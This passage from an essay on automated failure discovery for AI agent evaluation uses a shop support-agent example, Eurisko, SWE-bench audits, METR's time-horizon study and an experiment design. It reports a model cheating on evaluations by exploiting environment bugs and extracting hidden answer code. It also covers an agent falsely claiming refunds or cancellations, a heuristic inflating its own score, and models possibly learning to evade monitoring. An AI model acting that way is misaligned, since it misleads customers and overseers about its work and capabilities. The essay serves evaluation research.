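All three fit every case found so far. The record-shop assistant in the story by Espírito Santo and colleagues has the same difficulty. He hears only examples of "grey music", so he can never be certain he has the right idea of the genre, however many songs the customer names. The customer can't be certain either, because she can check only a finite number of his suggestions.

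The assistant in the story can only listen, but a failure finder can create the cases it needs. It writes one conversation in which the agent falsely claims to have cancelled an order, and another in which the agent gives the wrong delivery time. The refund criterion passes both, the criterion about actions flags only the first, and the criterion about falsehoods flags both. The engineer says that the false cancellation belongs with the invented refunds and that wrong delivery times are a separate problem. Only the criterion about actions fits both answers. This doesn't prove that it is correct, and a later case may require splitting it again.

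The judge model now applies the new criterion to the 600 old conversations. Earlier examples assumed that the new failure test makes no mistakes, but here it makes some. It flags 7 conversations that used to pass, and 4 of these are the invented refunds. In the other 3, the agent said "I have passed on your feedback", and the judge found no record of this because the shop doesn't keep one. The engineer limits the criterion to actions that the shop records, and the number of flagged conversations falls to 4. This is exception-barring, and the test will now miss false claims about feedback.

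Re-scoring also requires the records as they were at the time of each conversation. Suppose the agent invents a refund on Monday, and a staff member notices and makes the payment on Wednesday. A judge that checks the live records on Friday will find a payment and pass the conversation. The failure finder must therefore store a copy of the relevant records with every conversation, so somebody must guess in advance which records could matter.

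Existing systems already automate much of this sequence.

| Step | What existing systems automate | What they leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Run and store conversations | Nearly all of it | Connecting outside records |
| Notice a broken expectation | Engler and colleagues' checkers infer rules and list exceptions | The templates for those rules |
| Look for similar cases | CART concentrates on categories with high risk scores. Grace and Maher's version, which follows the broken rule, is a proposal | Providing the variables that such a search needs |
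| Decide that the cases are failures | Judge models, for kinds of failure that their criteria cover | New kinds of failure, through ratings in GrowLoop and the definition of success in RuHarness |
| Draft a new criterion | GrowLoop and RuHarness | Little, once the ratings or outcomes exist |
| Re-score old results | GrowLoop, on its rated replies, and Petri, if somebody supplies a new rubric | Reading the verdicts that changed |

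In this example, the engineer reads 16 listed conversations, 5 follow-up cases, 2 test cases and 7 changed verdicts. At ten minutes each, these take five hours, while reading the whole run would take 100. Deciding that invented refunds are failures takes little of that time, but without that decision the failure finder would have no basis for choosing a criterion about missing payments over one about customers who rhyme.

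A language model could also make this decision, and would very likely classify an invented refund as dishonest. But if the same model also proposes the criterion, applies it and approves the result, a mistaken idea of failure could pass through every step unchallenged.

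## How could a revised failure concept be checked?

Suppose the shop's failure finder proposes two new criteria: a sensible one that flags claims about actions the agent did not carry out, and a silly one that flags replies in rhyme. The old failure test would count every extra report from either criterion as a false alarm, while a new test that included either criterion would count all of that criterion's reports as correct.

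The engineer needs an anchor, a standard that stays fixed while the failure test changes. It could be people's ratings or customers' later complaints. Any anchor will lead the engineer to accept some bad revisions and reject some good ones, and a program that can edit the anchor may raise its score without improving anything.

### A program that edited its own rules

That happened to Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to generate new concepts in fields from number theory to chip design. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so heuristics could also create and alter one another. Each heuristic had a "Worth" score of up to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been.

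*EURISKO* describes a heuristic, H59, that quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat, the program's creator, could not at first see why it was rated so highly. He then found that whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to write because the heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program to where the heuristics could not modify it.

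Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. By luck, this was one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

Protecting the scoring code prevents a rule from falsely raising its own score, but it doesn't show that the other rules are any good. Lenat did much of that checking himself. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed about 60% of Eurisko's best-known success to himself and 40% to the program.

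That success came in a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles and drew design rules from the winning fleets. Its own fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

Eurisko could not rewrite its standard of success, which was winning battles. This standard worked well for the tournament, but Lenat says that Eurisko mostly found loopholes and learned little about real naval design. For example, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Tricks like this will pass a fixed standard if they satisfy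 the rules.

Lenat adds that a program can't use a simulator to get beyond the knowledge that went into it. Given a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program that rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics. Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that AM caused a stir, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat came to see AM's success as something of a fluke. AM made small changes to short definitions in the programming language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that many of the altered definitions were useful. Similar changes to page-long heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Results improved after Lenat split the heuristics into many small parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

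Lenat and Brown also conclude in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial to what it discovers. A failure finder that revises its criteria well in one field may, like AM, have a representation that happens to suit that field, so it is worth checking in other fields too.

### Four possible anchors

RuHarness checked its criteria against task outcomes. GrowLoop checked its rubric against experts' ratings and its test conversations against a ranking of models. A shop could also wait for real incidents. The table gives one mistake of each kind for each anchor.

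| Anchor | A good criterion it might reject | A bad criterion it might approve |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes: the customer says the problem is solved | No claims of refunds that the agent has not issued, since the claims please customers | No identity checks, since the checks annoy customers |
| Human labels: experts rate conversations | The same criterion, if the experts can't see the payment records | No blunt refusals, even when the refusal is correct |
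| An external ranking: stronger models should score better | No convincing fake reference numbers, if only strong models can invent them | No spelling mistakes, if weak models make more of them |
| Later incidents: complaints and disputed payments | No reading out of addresses to strangers, since customers seldom find out | No refusals of refunds on old orders, since customers complain about them |

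The second column matters most to a tester looking for failures that nobody listed, and the third matters most to anyone who has to act on the tester's reports.

Evidence from coding benchmarks is relevant to the first three anchors. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in open-source software and runs hidden tests on the model's solution. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This raised the question of whether the models or the problems were responsible for the remaining failures.

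OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on particular details of the code and rejected many correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned.
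- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is about 82, and a model that scores 80.9% on the full set fails only about 95. Faults in the benchmark could therefore explain most of the best models' remaining failures. Three experts had reviewed and passed all 82 problems, so a bad failure test can survive even careful human labelling.

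The flaws also affect rankings. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not mention. A model can therefore rank higher because it saw the answers in training, and a failure test revised to match that ranking would repeat the error.

Task outcomes have a similar weakness, because a copied solution can pass the tests as easily as an original one. According to The Decoder, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

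### Who checks the anchor?

An anchor also contains an idea of failure. If experts' ratings decide whether the shop's new criterion is an improvement, those ratings need checking too, as does any standard used to check them, and so on without end.

The coding benchmarks went through several rounds of this. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and the human review in 2024 was meant to fix its faults. After the reviewed version also proved faulty, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's article to 8 July.

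In this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Neither total includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The shop's original failure test has the same fault. The comparison gives some reason to keep people involved in checking for what a test leaves out, although nobody has shown that the engineers' higher figure is correct.

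An anchor can be useful even though the regress rules out a final proof that it is correct. It helps if the anchor is broader than the failure test. The shop's rubric might require a payment record for each claimed refund, while the anchor is the question of whether the owner, with all the records, would want to apologise to the customer. The owner can apply this broader question to cases that no rubric covers yet. But people disagree more about broad questions because they interpret them differently. GrowLoop's three experts all agreed on only about half of the new replies they rated.

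Revising the anchor more slowly than the failure test also helps. If the rubric changes every week and the anchor once a year, the shop can compare 52 rubrics against the same standard. The wargame's organisers did something like this when they closed loopholes between tournaments. But slow revision isn't always possible. OpenAI replaced SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months.

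Checking a revised failure concept against two sources of evidence with different weaknesses is safer than relying on one. For example, if a new criterion counts invented refunds as failures, customers' satisfaction would count against it, while experts with the payment records would support it. The disagreement wouldn't settle whether the criterion is right, but the engineer would know where to look.

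### One model, three scores

Changing the definition of failure can change a measurement enormously, even if the system under test stays the same. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

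METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

As a simplified example of why the rule matters, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

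Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The most generous rule raises its score more than twentyfold. The usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work to expect from the model. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

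METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. This evidence came from outside the evaluation that produced the figures, but it also has limitations. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a long-term trend would count against a sudden jump even if one had occurred. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

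The evaluation also shows a problem with using later incidents as an anchor. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, since this suggested it would also catch worse behaviour. If future models were caught misbehaving much less often, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. For the shop, fewer complaints about refunds could mean that the agent invents fewer refunds or that it has become better at putting customers off.

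### Carrying a goal into a new description

A change of description can make an old failure test impossible to apply. Suppose a test penalizes "rude tone", and the tester replaces its list of tones with ten learned numbers. Those numbers might not include one that corresponds to rudeness. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for an artificial agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model without those things, the goal no longer has a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

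His solution maps each state in the new model to one or more states in the old model, with probabilities. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

new value of x = sum over all old states y of (probability that x corresponds to y) × (old value of y)

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

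To find the mapping, a program looks for translations between the two models that let each predict the other. It translates a state from the new model to the old, uses the old model to predict the result of a move, translates that result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the agent would sense. The program adjusts the translations step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

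In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the corresponding end of the old one. The second position mapped to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle position to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. Only the right end has any value, so the agent still goes there, as it should. If the four old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

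de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. In the shop, connecting the payment records is like adding a new sense, so the method would not cover it as it stands.

Even a perfect mapping would not help to approve a new failure concept, because it preserves the old judgement, including its omissions. In the shop's old description, a real refund and an invented one are both polite replies without private data, so both would map to that old state and pass.

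It could still help the engineer distinguish a new description from a revised failure test. If an old verdict changes when the tester adopts a new description, either the mapping is wrong or somebody has also revised the failure test. The engineer can simply repair a wrong mapping, but a revised test needs support from an anchor.

### An experiment

An experiment could test whether revising the failure concept helps. Unlike in the earlier tests with implanted behaviours, most of the planted faults should be ones that the testers' initial failure test does not classify as failures.

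One team prepares 30 versions of the shop's agent. Five have faults that the starting test covers, such as insults. Fifteen have faults it does not cover, including invented refunds, false cancellations and promises of delivery on days when the depot is closed. Some of these faults appear only under conditions that the starting input description leaves out, such as an old order. The other ten versions have no faults, but several have harmless oddities, such as answering in rhyme. The team keeps secret which versions have which faults.

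Four testers then examine every version with the same language model, budget and access to records:

- The search-only tester can change only how it picks the next message.
- The description tester can also change how it describes inputs and behaviour.
- The revising tester can also rewrite its failure test.
- The broad tester has the same freedom as the description tester, but its fixed failure test asks whether anything would worry the shop's owner.

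The first three testers start with the two questions about insults and private data. The comparison includes the broad tester because a judge model may recognize an invented refund without a new criterion. If the broad tester does as well as the revising tester, the rewriting was unnecessary.

A panel of five people scores the reports without knowing which faults the team planted or which tester sent each report. They see the full conversation and the shop's records, and decide whether the conversation contains a failure before they read the tester's explanation. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit likewise formed their own view before they read the automated analysis. No tester receives the panel's verdicts during the experiment. If each tester submits at most five reports per version, each panel member reads up to 600 reports, which takes up to 100 hours at ten minutes per report.

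Counting reports alone would be unfair to the search-only and description testers, which keep the starting test, so the team should also count the planted faults that appear in each tester's stored conversations. The panel should also read a random sample of unreported conversations to estimate how many other failures the testers missed.

At the end, each tester freezes its failure test and applies it to new conversations that no tester wrote. The conversations contain variations on the planted faults, such as an agent that falsely claims to have changed an address.

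| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The description tester's logs contain more planted faults than the search-only tester's | The original descriptions kept the search away from some faults |
| The revising tester reports many outside faults, raises few false alarms and catches the variations | It has formed a useful new failure concept |
| It reports more faults, but false alarms rise just as fast | It has mostly become less selective |
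| It catches the planted faults but misses the variations | Its new criteria are too narrow |
| It misses insults that the other testers report | The revision has damaged the old concept |
| The broad tester does equally well | The judge model already had the ideas it needed |
| The faults are in the logs, but no tester reports them | The testers had no usable sign that their concepts were incomplete |
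| The panel upholds a report of a fault that nobody planted | The tester has found something that the team did not think of |

With only 15 outside faults, a difference of 9 finds to 7 could easily be chance, but 12 to 3 would be hard to dismiss. The team should repeat the runs and decide in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate for each extra fault found.

The panel is also an anchor, and it may reject a report because the harm is unfamiliar. The team could test for this by including cases from real incidents that experts first dismissed and later recognized as failures. If the panel rejects those cases, its other rejections are weak evidence that a tester was wrong.
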